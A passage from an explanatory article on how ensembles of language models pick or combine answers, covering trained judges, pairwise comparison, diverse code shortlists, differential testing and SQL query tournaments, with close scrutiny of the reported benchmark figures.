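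This formula doesn't refer to a majority, so only the choice of examples makes the training "anti-consensus". The earlier version of the paper used only questions that the majority got wrong. A judge trained that way could learn a new shortcut of siding with the minority. The revised version includes forks with different levels of support for the right branch and varies the order of the branches, so that neither popularity nor position reveals the right one. In the earlier experiments, Yang and colleagues' choice of examples raised accuracy by 1.1 to 2.4 percentage points over ordinary DPO.

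Hiding the number of supporters from the judge would be a simpler precaution. The order of the branches also has some influence. When Yang and colleagues shuffled it, the trained judge changed 11.9% of its decisions on one benchmark and 6.1% on another, though overall accuracy moved by less than one point.

### How much AgentAuditor improves on a vote

Yang and colleagues replaced the vote with AgentAuditor in four multi-agent systems and tested them on GSM8K, MATH, AMC (competition mathematics) and MMLU. Average accuracy rose by 2.7 to 3.6 points, depending on the system, with a mean of 3.2. The earlier version reported a gain of 3.3 points in a fifth system. The gains were largest on GSM8K and AMC and smallest on MMLU, where they were between 1 and 2 points.

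They also measured accuracy separately on questions where the majority was right and on minority-correct cases:

| | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, minority-correct | AMC, majority right | AMC, minority-correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Plain judge | 89.60% | 6.70% (probably a misprint) | 83.33% | 72.73% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.28% | 65.35% | 91.67% | 81.82% |

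On GSM8K, AgentAuditor picks the correct answer in about two thirds of minority-correct cases, but gets wrong 2.7% of the questions that a vote gets right. At these rates, it is more accurate than voting if there is more than one minority-correct case for every 24 questions with a correct majority. On AMC, where it gets wrong 8.3% of the questions that a vote gets right, the threshold is about one for every ten.

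The plain judge's 6.70% is hard to believe. The earlier version put AgentAuditor's lead over the judge at about 9 points on both benchmarks, which fits the AMC figures but would place the judge near 56% on GSM8K. With the rates in the table, the judge also could not score above about 77% on GSM8K in any of the four systems, yet its reported scores are between 82.6% and 83.9%. A missing first digit, with 56.70% printed as 6.70%, would explain most of the conflict. The AMC percentages match 9 and 8 correct answers out of 11, so AgentAuditor's lead there may be a single question.

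AgentAuditor's advantage over a plain judge is also uncertain in the main results. Its average lead across these four systems was 1.9 points in the earlier version and is 3.7 points in the revised version. The lead grew because the judge's scores fell, while the scores of AgentAuditor and the vote did not change.

All the models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the stronger ones gained less. On GSM8K, AgentAuditor added 3.3 to 4.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.4 to 0.7 with Qwen2.5-7B, whose vote was already right on more than 92% of questions. The Qwen model's vote left fewer errors to correct, and AgentAuditor also removed a smaller share of them (7–9%, compared with 10–15% for the Llama model). These results provide little evidence about models as strong as the current leading ones.

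Tests on two question-answering benchmarks separate the effect of the tree from that of the training. MuSiQue asks questions that require several facts from supplied passages, and TriviaQA asks for general knowledge. Each method chose among the same three candidates. The numbers of answers fixed and spoiled, calculated from Yang and colleagues' percentages, are approximate:

| | MuSiQue accuracy | Fixed / spoiled | TriviaQA accuracy | Fixed / spoiled |
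|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 29.8% | – | 59.9% | – |
| Plain judge | 30.5% | 147 / 131 | 58.5% | 152 / 192 |
| AgentAuditor, untrained | 32.3% | 124 / 63 | 60.9% | 105 / 73 |
| AgentAuditor, trained | 34.2% | 186 / 80 | 63.4% | 137 / 32 |

The untrained version of AgentAuditor scores about 2 points higher than the plain judge on each benchmark, and training adds about 2 more. On TriviaQA, the plain judge corrected more of the majority vote's errors than the trained AgentAuditor did, but it also changed six times as many correct answers to wrong ones. Much of AgentAuditor's advantage there came from keeping the majority answer when it was correct.

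When the vote was wrong, usually none of the three candidates was right, so no judge could have picked a correct answer. This was true of 83% of the vote's errors on MuSiQue and 76% on TriviaQA.

### Comparing whole solutions in pairs

A judge can also compare solutions without a tree. Yao, Gastpar and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Consistency*, combine three kinds of evidence: how many candidates give an answer, how good each candidate looks by itself, and how it fares against candidates with other answers. In simplified form, the score of answer a is

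S(a) = μ Σᵢ hᵢ + Σ_b p(a beats b).

The first sum runs over the candidates that give answer a, and hᵢ is the judge's score for candidate i on its own. The second sum runs over the other answers, and p(a beats b) is the judge's average probability that a solution with answer a is better than one with answer b. The constant μ sets the balance between the two sums. Without the second sum, the rule is a weighted vote, and if every hᵢ is also 1, it is a plain majority vote. The full formula also penalises an answer whose supporting solutions get different results against the same opponent.

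In the shoe-shop example, suppose the judge scores each of the three solutions that forget the discount (A) at 0.6, the correct one (B) at 0.7 and the one that leaves out the shirts (C) at 0.3. When comparing pairs, it prefers B to A with probability 80%, B to C with probability 90% and A to C with probability 60%.

| Answer | Sum of single scores | Sum of pairwise scores | Total, μ = 0.5 | Total, μ = 1 |
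|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (160 dollars) | 1.8 | 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 | 1.70 | 2.60 |
| B (144 dollars) | 0.7 | 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7 | 2.05 | 2.40 |
| C (108 dollars) | 0.3 | 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

A weighted vote returns A. Joint Consistency returns B if μ is 0.5 and A if μ is 1, so the number of supporters can still outweigh the comparisons. Yao and colleagues generally got the best results with μ between 0.5 and 1, whichever model was the judge.

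An earlier version of *Joint Consistency* reports a case in which six models counted the paths between two given squares of a 3 × 10 grid that visit every square once. Four answered 2, one answered 128, and one gave the right answer, 254. The judge gave the right solution a perfect score of 1.0, but the four that answered 2 scored 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, a total of 1.2, so a weighted vote returned 2. The pairwise comparisons alone narrowly favoured 254.

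A pool of 100 candidates contains 4,950 pairs, but if the candidates give only ten different answers, there are 45 pairs of answers. Yao and colleagues therefore compare a few solutions for each answer, and can limit the comparisons to the most common answers.

The method was tested on solutions to mathematics competition problems from up to 58 models. Across all the problems, its accuracy ranged from 0.8 points below to 2.7 points above that of a weighted vote. It was 2.5 to 4 points more accurate than the vote on the 20 hardest problems, and within a point of it on the rest.

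Pairwise judgements can lower accuracy if nothing constrains them. On one competition, three standard methods that rank answers by their wins and losses scored 68–69%, while a plain vote scored 93.3%. Joint Consistency, which used the same judgements as the three ranking methods, scored 94.3%.

Comparing more answers can also lower accuracy. On a selection of hard problems in the earlier version, comparisons among the four most common answers reached 85.6% accuracy, against 62.5% for a weighted vote. Comparisons among the top 20 cost about 21 times as much and reached only 63.1%. A likely reason is that each added rare answer gives the judge another chance to choose a persuasive but wrong answer.

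### Counting support for each step

In *Reasoning Consensus*, Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026) also break solutions into steps and merge the matching ones, but their program counts how many solutions contain each step instead of having a judge decide which branch is right. It builds a graph instead of a tree, so a step can depend on several earlier ones and solutions that separated can meet again.

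A fact with no premises gets a weight equal to the share of solutions that state it. For any other step c,

weight of c = share of solutions containing c × average weight of its premises.

If different solutions derive the step from different premises, the program uses the best-supported set. For example, if 8 of 12 solutions contain a step and its best-supported premises have an average weight of 0.5, the step's weight is 8/12 × 0.5 = 0.33. The program chooses the answer with the highest weight.

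In one tax question, 12 solutions split six to six. The best-supported argument for the wrong answer relied on a miscalculation of 28% of $33,217 that appeared in only two solutions. The steps behind the right answer had more support, so the program chose it. Across all tied votes, the method was right 8.6 percentage points more often than a random choice between the leading answers.

Ties are only a small part of the total. With 12 solutions from four small models on seven benchmarks, Reasoning Consensus scored 69.4% and a majority vote scored 69.0%. Reasoning Consensus corrected the vote 110 times and replaced a right answer with a wrong one 91 times, a difference that could easily be chance. It also used 4.1 times as many tokens.

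The graph may be more useful to people who have to check an answer. Parulekar and colleagues asked 18 participants to find the main step behind the majority's answer and the step where two answers diverge. Participants were right 82% of the time whether they used the graphs or a tally of votes, but they took a median of 3.4 minutes per question with the graphs and 5.1 with the tally. Fourteen preferred the graphs.

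If three models write the same reasoning step, AgentAuditor merges the copies so that the judge can weigh the argument once, while Reasoning Consensus gives the step more weight. Giving repeated steps more weight works best when the models err independently. If they share a misconception, the faulty step looks well supported. The vote-delegation method of Sakai and colleagues, which favours answers reached by similar reasoning, carries the same risk.

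### When a fork is easier to judge than the problem

Choosing between two branches is easiest when they differ on something the judge can look up or calculate. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a logic puzzle about which of many people tell the truth. One solution fails because it relies on a statement that nobody in the puzzle makes. Solving the puzzle requires following a long chain of claims, but a judge can settle this disagreement by checking whether the statement appears in the text.

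A model can recognise a correct solution that it rarely produces. On one AIME problem, only one of Gemini 1.5 Pro's 200 solutions reached the right answer, 601, while 124 reached 1. When the model graded its solutions, it gave the correct one a score of 98% and those that answered 1 no more than 36%.

Yang and colleagues' results on GSM8K support the same conclusion. The model that re-solved each problem recovered 34.65% of the minority-correct cases and kept 76.87% of the correct majorities, both well below AgentAuditor's rates. But AgentAuditor's judge was specially trained for its task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the advantage of judging over solving.

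The advantage disappears when all of the difficulty lies in the step where the candidates diverge. If two candidates name different authors for a book and no source is at hand, judging between them requires the same knowledge as answering the question. Choosing between two methods can be equally hard, since both may look sensible for several steps before one fails. Sometimes both methods are valid, as with the two routes to 3/8 in the coin example, and the judge has to make a choice that doesn't matter.

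Some models are poor judges even when they see both solutions side by side. Zhao and colleagues assembled pairs of one right and one wrong solution from cases that had given Gemini 1.5 Pro trouble, and asked other models which was right. Guessing would score 50%, and GPT-4o scored 43%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 56% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 58%. Two models trained to reason at length, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o1-preview, scored 80% and 84.5%. All five models are now old, but the gap suggests that a judge needs enough tokens to work through the disagreement. AgentAuditor's judge writes only about 105 tokens per question.

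A judge can also make mistakes when it sees only a small part of a solution. When Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro check the pieces of each solution in separate conversations instead of checking the solution whole, the share of wrong solutions it accepted rose from 17% to 23% on MATH and from 7% to 14% on AIME. It also rejected more correct solutions. Gemini was checking single solutions, not comparing two at the point where they diverge, but AgentAuditor's short window could cause similar mistakes when a step depends on something much earlier or later.

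A judge that is good enough to settle every disagreement between candidates may not need the ensemble. Yao and colleagues used Joint Consistency to choose among solutions to AIME 2025 problems from an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. A plain vote scored 83.1%, while Joint Consistency scored 87.1% with the same DeepSeek model as judge and 93.5% with GPT-OSS-20B. Since the DeepSeek model was judging its own solutions, the comparisons must have added something that the vote missed. The larger gain with GPT-OSS-20B may owe more to that model's own mathematical ability, so the 93.5% should be compared with the score GPT-OSS-20B would get by solving the problems itself with the same amount of computation.

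## Code and database queries: varied shortlists and tests that tell candidates apart

An ensemble can run candidate programs and database queries, so it can compare their behaviour as well as their text. If a test suite exists, the ensemble can run it on every program in a shortlist and return one that passes, without first judging which is correct, so the shortlist needs only one correct program even if the rest are wrong.

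### Keeping ten programs out of a hundred

*Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (Vallecillos Ruiz, Hort and Moonen, 2026) compared ways of choosing such a shortlist. It used ten open-weight models from five families, with one model of about 7 or 8 billion parameters and one of 12 to 16 billion from each family. Every model wrote ten candidates for each problem, and a selection rule kept ten of the resulting 100. The shortlist was kept to ten because developers rarely look at more proposed fixes than that, and testing large projects takes a lot of computation. A problem counted as solved if at least one of the ten candidates compiled and passed its tests.

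Some of the rules rely on a similarity score such as CodeBLEU, which compares two pieces of code by their wording, their grammatical structure and the flow of data between their variables. A candidate's total is the sum of its similarities to all the others in the pool. The consensus rule keeps the ten candidates with the highest totals, and the outlier rule keeps the ten with the lowest. A further rule builds a spread-out set:

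1. Put the candidates with the highest and lowest totals on the shortlist.
2. Measure how far each remaining candidate is from those already on the shortlist.
3. Add the candidate that is farthest away.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the shortlist is full.

This method is greedy, meaning that it makes the best available choice at each step and never revises an earlier one. Suppose six candidates have totals of 9.0, 8.9, 8.8, 6.0, 3.0 and 1.0, the shortlist has four places, and distance means the gap to the nearest total already on the list. The rule starts with 9.0 and 1.0. It then adds 6.0, which is 3.0 from 9.0, followed by 3.0, which is 2.0 from 1.0. The consensus rule would keep 9.0, 8.9, 8.8 and 6.0, and the first three may be almost the same program.

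The table shows how many problems each rule solved with the pool from all ten models. Defects4J contains bugs from large open-source Java projects, HumanEval-Java contains bugs in single short functions, and LiveCodeBench contains competition problems that require writing a program.

| Problems solved | Defects4J (525) | HumanEval-Java (164) | LiveCodeBench (454) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, ten candidates | 112 | 122 | 155 |
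| Equal share, one candidate per model | 97 | 123 | 169 |
| Consensus by CodeBLEU | 25 | 69 | 103 |
| Outliers by CodeBLEU | 129 | 109 | 107 |
| Spread-out set by CodeBLEU | 164 | 127 | 160 |
| Consensus by model confidence | 122 | 113 | 112 |
| All 100 candidates | 205 | 141 | 185 |

On Defects4J, the spread-out set solved 80% of the bugs that the whole pool could solve, while the consensus shortlist solved 12%. Vallecillos Ruiz and colleagues call this failure the popularity trap. The models often write similar programs that are wrong in the same way, so a rule that rewards similarity fills the shortlist with them.

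### How far the popularity trap extends

The study measures coverage, which is easier to achieve than a single right answer. Suppose that 60 of the 100 candidates are near-copies of one right program and the other 40 are wrong in 40 different ways. A consensus shortlist would contain ten right programs, while a varied one might contain one right program and nine wrong ones. With a test suite, both shortlists solve the problem. Without one, a random pick is always right from the consensus shortlist but right only 10% of the time from the varied one. The experiment supports varied shortlists when a verifier can check the candidates afterwards, but it provides no evidence that variety can identify the right program. A program can also pass an incomplete test suite and still be wrong.

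Near-duplicates also hurt the consensus rule. Each model produced its ten candidates by beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial texts in parallel and often produces slight variations on one program. Ten near-copies are worth little more than one attempt. The rule probably also did poorly on the repair benchmarks because all the candidates are edited versions of the same faulty function, so the candidate closest to all the others may be one that barely changes it. On LiveCodeBench, where the models write programs from scratch, the consensus rule solved 103 problems, which is still well below the best model but far better than its very poor result on Defects4J.

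CodeBLEU compares the text of programs, but programs with similar text can behave differently. Changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" barely affects the score but can break a program, while two correct programs may use entirely different methods. The popularity trap therefore reveals little about votes on what programs output. In *Enhancing LLM Code Generation with Ensembles*, Mahmud, Duan and colleagues (2025) propose using similarity in the opposite way, as the basis for a structured vote among programs from different models.

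Another form of consensus did much better on Defects4J. Vallecillos Ruiz and colleagues measured how uncertain each model in the ensemble was when reading each candidate, then added up the scores across models. Keeping the ten candidates with the lowest uncertainty per byte of code solved 122 bugs, nearly five times as many as consensus by CodeBLEU. The result reversed when they summed uncertainty over the whole program. The candidates with the lowest totals solved only 53 bugs and those with the highest solved 133, probably because longer programs accumulate more uncertainty, so the rule largely selected by length. Under all the measures, a set of candidates spread across the range of scores did better than either extreme.

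But giving each model an equal share of the shortlist often works as well as choosing candidates for variety. On LiveCodeBench, a shortlist with one candidate from each model solved 169 problems, more than the shortlist chosen for variety using CodeBLEU and one fewer than the best shortlist chosen for variety using any measure. An equal share already guarantees some variety, and it uses each model's most probable program. On Defects4J, equal shares did worse than the best single model because many of the ten places went to weak models.

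The headline comparison of 205 bugs with 112 also overstates the benefit of mixing models, because the ensemble had 100 attempts at each bug and the best model had ten. Vallecillos Ruiz and colleagues did not test 100 attempts by one model. Their results for pairs of models are more informative, because a pair produces only 20 candidates. For all 45 pairs, on all three benchmarks, a varied shortlist of ten solved more problems than the better model's own ten candidates. A shortlist split equally between the two models did worse than the better model in 17 of the 45 pairs on Defects4J, by as many as 15 bugs.

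Weak models can still contribute to an ensemble. The larger version of CodeLlama fixed 47 Defects4J bugs, fewer than half as many as the best model, but five of those were bugs that none of the other four larger models fixed. Adding the five smaller models to the five larger ones raised the number of bugs the pool could fix from 181 to 205. All ten models are small compared with current leading models, so it is unknown how much of this would carry over to them.

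### Finding an input that separates two programs

Without a test suite, the ensemble has to choose between programs that disagree. Software testers have long used differential testing, which means running several implementations of the same specification on the same inputs. If two programs give different outputs for the same input, testers know that at least one is wrong, even if they don't know the correct output.

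Consider this task: "Add up the prices in an order and add a delivery charge of 5. An empty order costs nothing." Two candidates differ only on an empty list:

```python
def total_1(prices):
    return sum(prices) + 5

def total_2(prices):
    if not prices:
        return 0
    return sum(prices) + 5
```

For the order [10, 20], both programs return 35. For the empty order [], the first returns 5 and the second returns 0. A judge who sees these outputs only needs to look up in the task whether an empty order costs 5 or nothing, instead of checking either program line by line. If five out of six candidates worked like `total_1`, a vote on their outputs would choose the wrong program. However, if the task did not mention empty orders, running the programs would expose the ambiguity without resolving it.

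Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *S**, automated this kind of comparison. Their method, also called S*, begins by having a model write 16 programs for a competition problem. The model revises each program up to twice after seeing how it performed on the public tests, the few sample inputs and outputs that come with the problem. S* then chooses one program:

1. A language model writes test inputs based on the problem description. The software runs every candidate on them and groups the candidates that give the same outputs.
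2. For each pair of groups, the software takes one program from each and asks the model for inputs that should make the two behave differently.
3. The software runs both programs on those inputs and shows the model the outputs. The model picks the better program, whose group gets a point.
4. The software returns a random program from the group with the most points.

A group's size doesn't affect its score, so a single program can outscore a group of fifteen. With S*, the model only has to compare two outputs that the programs produced, so it doesn't need to work out the correct output in advance. When a model writes ordinary tests, it has to supply the expected output for each input, and it often gets this wrong.

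The method depends heavily on step 1, because S* compares only programs in different groups. If every input written in that step is an order with at least one item, `total_1` and `total_2` end up in the same group. S* then never looks for an input that separates them, and if five of the six candidates work like `total_1`, it has a one-in-six chance of returning the right program.

### How much of the gain comes from the comparison

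The table below shows accuracy on 511 LiveCodeBench problems, counting a program as correct if it passes hidden tests. Majority voting groups 16 programs by their outputs and picks one from the largest group. Debugging alone revises a single program using the public tests.

| Model | Single program | Majority vote | Debugging alone | S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 29.4% | 40.5% | 39.9% | 54.4% |
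| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 47.4% | 55.9% | 59.5% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.9% | 46.6% | 51.7% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 69.1% | 75.8% | 70.1% | 85.7% |
| o1-mini | 76.5% | 81.6% | 79.9% | 85.3% |

S* beats the vote by 4 to 15 percentage points, but most of that lead probably comes from the public tests. The programs in the vote had not been debugged, and they included those that failed the public tests.

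In a separate experiment, Li, Cao and colleagues compared four ways of selecting among debugged programs from four models, using only programs that had passed the public tests. Picking a program at random scored 53.8% on average. Picking the program that passed the most model-written tests scored 55.3%, having a model compare the code without running it scored 55.7%, and S* scored 57.5%. Distinguishing inputs therefore added about 2 points to a judge's accuracy, a small gain from a single run. Li, Cao and colleagues report an average of 53.1% for model-written tests and conclude that they don't help, but the paper's figures for the four models average 55.3%. The experiment didn't include a majority vote among the same programs, so it doesn't show whether S* selects better than a vote.

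On CodeContests, a set of 165 harder problems, Li, Cao and colleagues also report oracle accuracy, the score a perfect selector would reach with the same candidates. For o1-mini, S* scored 48.5%, compared with an oracle accuracy of 58.2%. For the other four models, S* reached between 73% and 90% of the oracle accuracy, and the candidate pool limited the score more than selection did. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, perfect selection would have solved only 12.1% of the problems.

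### Using the differences to take a better vote

A language model may fail to think of the input on which two programs differ. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, use a fuzzer instead, a tool that keeps altering inputs and saves those that reach new parts of a program's code. Their system, DiffCodeGen, runs the fuzzer on one of 18 candidates for a minute and then runs all 18 on the saved inputs. The distance between two programs is

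d(p, q) = number of inputs on which p and q differ / number of inputs on which both ran.

DiffCodeGen uses these distances to divide the programs into two clusters, then returns the program in the larger cluster with the smallest total distance to the others. No judge decides which outputs are right, so the result is still a form of majority vote. In the delivery example, suppose the fuzzer saves 200 inputs and only one is an empty list. The two versions are only 0.005 apart, and DiffCodeGen returns the more common one, even though the fuzzer found the input on which it fails.

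Without access to public tests, DiffCodeGen beat a majority vote with six of seven models on LiveCodeBench. With GPT-4o mini, it scored 54.4% and the vote scored 46.6%. One of its larger leads, with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, looks doubtful. DiffCodeGen scored 54.0% with that model, and He and colleagues report 45.5% for the vote, which is less than the model scored with a single program. Li, Cao and colleagues obtained 55.9% from a vote with the same model on the same problems.

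DiffCodeGen also raised the scores of a stronger model, GPT-5 nano, from 88.5% to 91.2% on one set of problems and from 82.5% to 87.1% on a later set. Rewording the prompt in 18 ways, such as replacing words with synonyms or adding a joke, gave slightly lower scores on the later set than sampling 18 programs from the original prompt.

He and colleagues also tested a version of S* without public tests, and it scored below the majority vote with four of the seven models. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B it scored 35.6%, compared with 54.4% for the full method in the original experiments. This suggests that the public tests matter a great deal, but it is not a clean test of the comparison step, because their version, as they describe it, rewards agreement by giving both programs a point when their outputs match, and the model does not judge which output is better. Their version also processed 27.2 million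 input tokens with that model, compared with 1.1 million for DiffCodeGen.

### Queries that agree on today's data

Text-to-SQL systems turn a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. A database can run every candidate query, so the usual voting method groups the queries by their results and picks one from the largest group. A query that fails to run is clearly wrong, but one that runs may still answer a different question from the user's.

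For example, a user asks how many orders each customer has placed. Some candidates combine the customer and order tables with an inner join, which drops customers who have no orders, while others use a left join, which keeps them and reports zero. If every customer has ordered something, both queries return the same table, so they count as equivalent in the vote. Their results differ once a customer registers without ordering anything, just as the two Python functions differ on an empty list.

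Researchers usually measure these systems by execution accuracy, the share of questions for which the system's query returns the same result as a reference query. Their main benchmark is BIRD, which has more than 12,000 questions about 95 large databases with realistic, untidy data. Execution accuracy doesn't penalise a flawed query that happens to return the right result on the current data, so some queries that score as correct may fail when the data changes.

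### Tournaments between queries

*CHASE-SQL* (Pourreza, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the vote with a tournament. The system generates queries with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, using three prompts. One asks the model to split the question into smaller ones, another asks it to imitate the steps a database takes to run a query, and the third gives it made-up examples that suit the database. Each prompt produces seven queries, for a total of 21 candidates. A model then tries to repair queries that fail to run or that return nothing.

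The method compares each pair of candidate queries twice, once in each order, because a model's choice can depend on which query it reads first. If both queries return the same result, each gets one point in total from the two comparisons. If the results differ, a smaller model that Pourreza and colleagues trained for this purpose reads the question, the two queries and the relevant part of the database's structure, then gives a point to the query it chooses in each comparison. The method selects the query with the most points.

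This tournament seems to reward popularity, since queries that agree give each other points, but the effect cancels out. Suppose that x candidates give result X and y give result Y, and that the trained model prefers Y with probability q. The expected scores are:

- for each candidate with result X: (x − 1) + 2y(1 − q)
- for each candidate with result Y: (y − 1) + 2xq

Y has the higher expected score whenever q is greater than one half, whatever the values of x and y. A candidate with the minority result gets fewer points from its own side, but it has more opponents on the other side to win points from. If 12 candidates give X, 9 give Y and q is 60%, the expected score is 18.2 points for an X candidate and 22.4 for a Y candidate.

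On BIRD's development set, Pourreza and colleagues compared the tournament with other ways of choosing:

| Selection method | Execution accuracy |
|---|---|
| One query, no selection | 63.0% |
| A model ranks all candidates at once | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 68.8% |
| Tournament | 73.0% |
| Perfect selector | 82.8% |

The tournament gained 4.2 points over the vote, about 30% of the possible improvement. Ranking all the candidates in one prompt did worse than the vote, so the benefit depends on how the model compares candidates. *JudgeSQL* (2025) also uses pairwise comparison, because scores for a whole set of queries were unstable.

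Training the selector was important. When one query in a pair was right and the other wrong, the trained model chose correctly 71% of the time, compared with 64% for untrained Gemini 1.5 Pro and 60% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If its errors were independent, a tournament with dozens of comparisons between two results would nearly always pick the right one, and the system would come close to the perfect selector. The system's much smaller gain implies that the selector tends to repeat mistakes across similar pairs, so many comparisons provide little more evidence than a few.

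With the prompt that supplies examples, a more varied pool helped the tournament but not the majority vote. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.5 to 1.8 increased the perfect selector's score from 74.8% to 79.7%. The tournament rose from 70.4% to 71.4%, about a fifth of that gain, while the majority vote fell from 67.3% to 66.9% because the right answers were less concentrated.

### Voting and pairwise selection in later systems

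Scores on BIRD have since risen. *ReToolSQL* (2026) lists test-set scores of 73.0% for CHASE-SQL, 75.6% for XiYan-SQL and 81.7% for Agentar-Scale-SQL, which refines its queries repeatedly and then selects one through a tournament. These systems use different models to write their queries, so the scores don't show how much the selection method contributed.

Comparisons within one system are better evidence, and they still favour trained selectors. In *XiYan-SQL* (2025), a trained selector beat a majority vote by about 3 points. But showing it the candidates in random order lowered its accuracy by 2.6 points in one setting and 5.2 in another, enough to eliminate most or all of that advantage. *R³-SQL* (2026) trains a pairwise selector by reinforcement learning with a reward for consistency, rather than only on labelled pairs.

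Voting remains common even among the best systems. *Data-aware candidate selection in NL2SQL translation via small separating instances* (2026) found 13 different systems with a published paper or code among the top 30 entries on the BIRD leaderboard. Five relied on a majority vote, and others combined a vote with rules or a model's judgement. Models that write better queries have also made voting harder to beat. In *Replacing Training with Memory* (2026), a vote among queries from two specialised models scored 70.0% to 71.4% on BIRD's development set, not far below CHASE-SQL's tournament. On EHRSQL, a benchmark of questions about health records, a vote with the same models scored only 38% to 40%.

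*SIRIUS-SQL* (2026) uses both kinds of evidence, combining agreement between results with pairwise judgements of the queries. It applies a fixed set of checks on the queries' structure only to near-ties. It reached 75.9% on the development set. Its developers paired their own query writer with each of three general models, and two of these pairings outscored Agentar-Scale-SQL on that set.

Sometimes every query in the pool contains the same mistake about the database. *From Benchmarks to Production* (2026), which rebuilt CHASE-SQL for comparison on complex financial data, points out that the system cannot explore the database interactively or look up what a name refers to. A user may ask about a company by its everyday name when the database stores it under a code in another table. If every candidate searches for the everyday name, the tournament has no correct query to choose.

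### Building data that expose the difference

A judge who reads two SQL queries has to imagine what they would return on data it can't see. Li, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *DPC*, make the difference visible by building a tiny database on which the two queries disagree. Their method takes one query from the largest group of matching results and one from the second largest, and then does the following:

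1. A model selects the tables and columns that the two queries need. The software checks that both queries run on an empty copy.
2. The model invents a few rows of data. If both queries return the same result, it tries again, up to a fixed limit.
3. The model solves the user's question a second time by writing a Python program for the tiny database.
4. The software returns the SQL query whose result is closer to the Python program's result.

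For the question about customers, the test data would need only Ana, with two orders, and Ben, with none. The inner join returns only Ana, while the left join returns Ana with 2 and Ben with 0. A correct Python program would go through the list of customers and report a zero for Ben, which favours the left join. Li, Ou and colleagues use Python as the second route because models have seen far more of it than of SQL. But the same model writes both, so if it has misread the question, the Python program may confirm the wrong query.

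With five candidates for each of 500 BIRD questions, the method scored 47.6% with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, compared with 46.4% for a majority vote. It scored 53.4% with DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with 51.2% for the vote, and 51.2% with GPT-5, compared with 49.4%. On Spider, a benchmark with simpler databases, it beat the vote by 1.0 to 1.6 points with all three models.

Li, Ou and colleagues report that with the Qwen model, the method corrected 21.4% of the cases in which the majority was wrong and got 3.0% of the cases in which the majority was right wrong. The 21.4% must refer only to cases in which a minority of the candidates was correct, since fixing a fifth of all the vote's errors would have gained far more than 1.2 points. There were 56 such cases, so the method fixed about 12 questions and got six or seven wrong that the vote had right. A difference that small could be chance in one experiment,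 but the method improved on the vote with all three models and on both benchmarks.

The invented data account for most of the improvement. Without the step that searches for data on which the queries differ, accuracy fell to 46.2%, slightly below the vote. Without the Python program, it fell only to 47.0%. The method shares a weakness with S*. It groups queries by their results on the existing database, so it never compares two queries that happen to agree there. It also considers only the two best-supported groups, so it would miss a right answer with less support.

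### Choosing between patches for real software

Competition programs and single queries are short, but fixing a bug in a large project may involve changes to several files, and a judge can't read the whole project. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Diversity Empowers Intelligence* with software agents, in which a language model searches a project, edits its files and sometimes runs its tests. Each agent proposes a patch, a set of changes meant to resolve an issue that a developer has reported.

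The selector, DEI, gives GPT-4o the issue, the relevant parts of the project, and the code before and after the patch. The model explains the issue, the relevant code, whether the patch changes the right place, how the patch would work and whether it conflicts with other code. It then scores the patch from 1 to 10. DEI repeats this ten times for each patch, averages the scores and returns the patch with the highest average. It doesn't run the patches or compare them with each other.

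The table shows the share of 300 SWE-Bench Lite issues resolved with ten patches per issue. Zhang, Yao and colleagues also ran three of the agents, Agentless, Aider and Moatless, ten times each.

| Source of the ten patches | Average patch | DEI | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten different agents | 26.6% | 35.7% | 54.3% |
| Ten runs of Agentless | 20.4% | 26.0% | 34.7% |
| Ten runs of Aider | 21.7% | 24.7% | 38.0% |
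| Ten runs of Moatless | 15.9% | 26.3% | 35.3% |

The ten agents had similar success rates but resolved very different issues. Only 4.7% of the issues were resolved by all ten, while more than half were resolved by at least one. DEI achieved a third of the gain that a perfect selector would have made over the average patch. It had already reached 35.0% with the first five agents, so the last five added almost nothing to its score, although they raised the perfect selector's by 6 points.

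Zhang, Yao and colleagues conclude that mixing agents is better than running one agent repeatedly. The comparison favours the mixed group, because its patches came from the agents' entries on the public leaderboard. Agentless scored 27.3% and Moatless 26.6% there, but their repeated runs averaged only 20.4% and 15.9%. DEI's largest improvement over the average patch, 10.3 points, came with the repeated runs of Moatless. The much higher ceiling for different agents is still good evidence that they fail on different issues.

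Smaller groups also beat their best members. With DEI, four open-source agents together resolved 34.3% of the issues, compared with 27.3% for the best of them alone. Two stronger agents resolved 50.6% and 43.0% separately and 55.0% together. Asking for explanations before the score improved results by 0.3 to 3 points in all four groups that Zhang, Yao and colleagues tested.

All these agents date from 2024, and DEI's selector had to judge each patch by reading it. Later work on software issues also ran the patches. Li, Cao and colleagues describe CodeMonkeys, a January 2025 system that generates several patches in parallel and has a model write and revise tests for them. Such tests can show that two patches behave differently, but the model still has to work out from the issue report which behaviour the developer wanted.

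## Writing a new answer from several candidates

A model that writes its own answer after reading the candidates can be right on a question that every candidate gets wrong, so synthesis doesn't have selection's upper limit on accuracy. It can also introduce an error when all the candidates are correct, which can't happen with selection.

### What the aggregator reads

The aggregator receives the question, the candidates and an instruction. Some systems include the candidates' reasoning, while others show only their final answers, which limits what the aggregator can combine. In the shoe-shop example, the answers 160 and 108 alone don't show that one candidate forgot the discount and the other left out the shirts.

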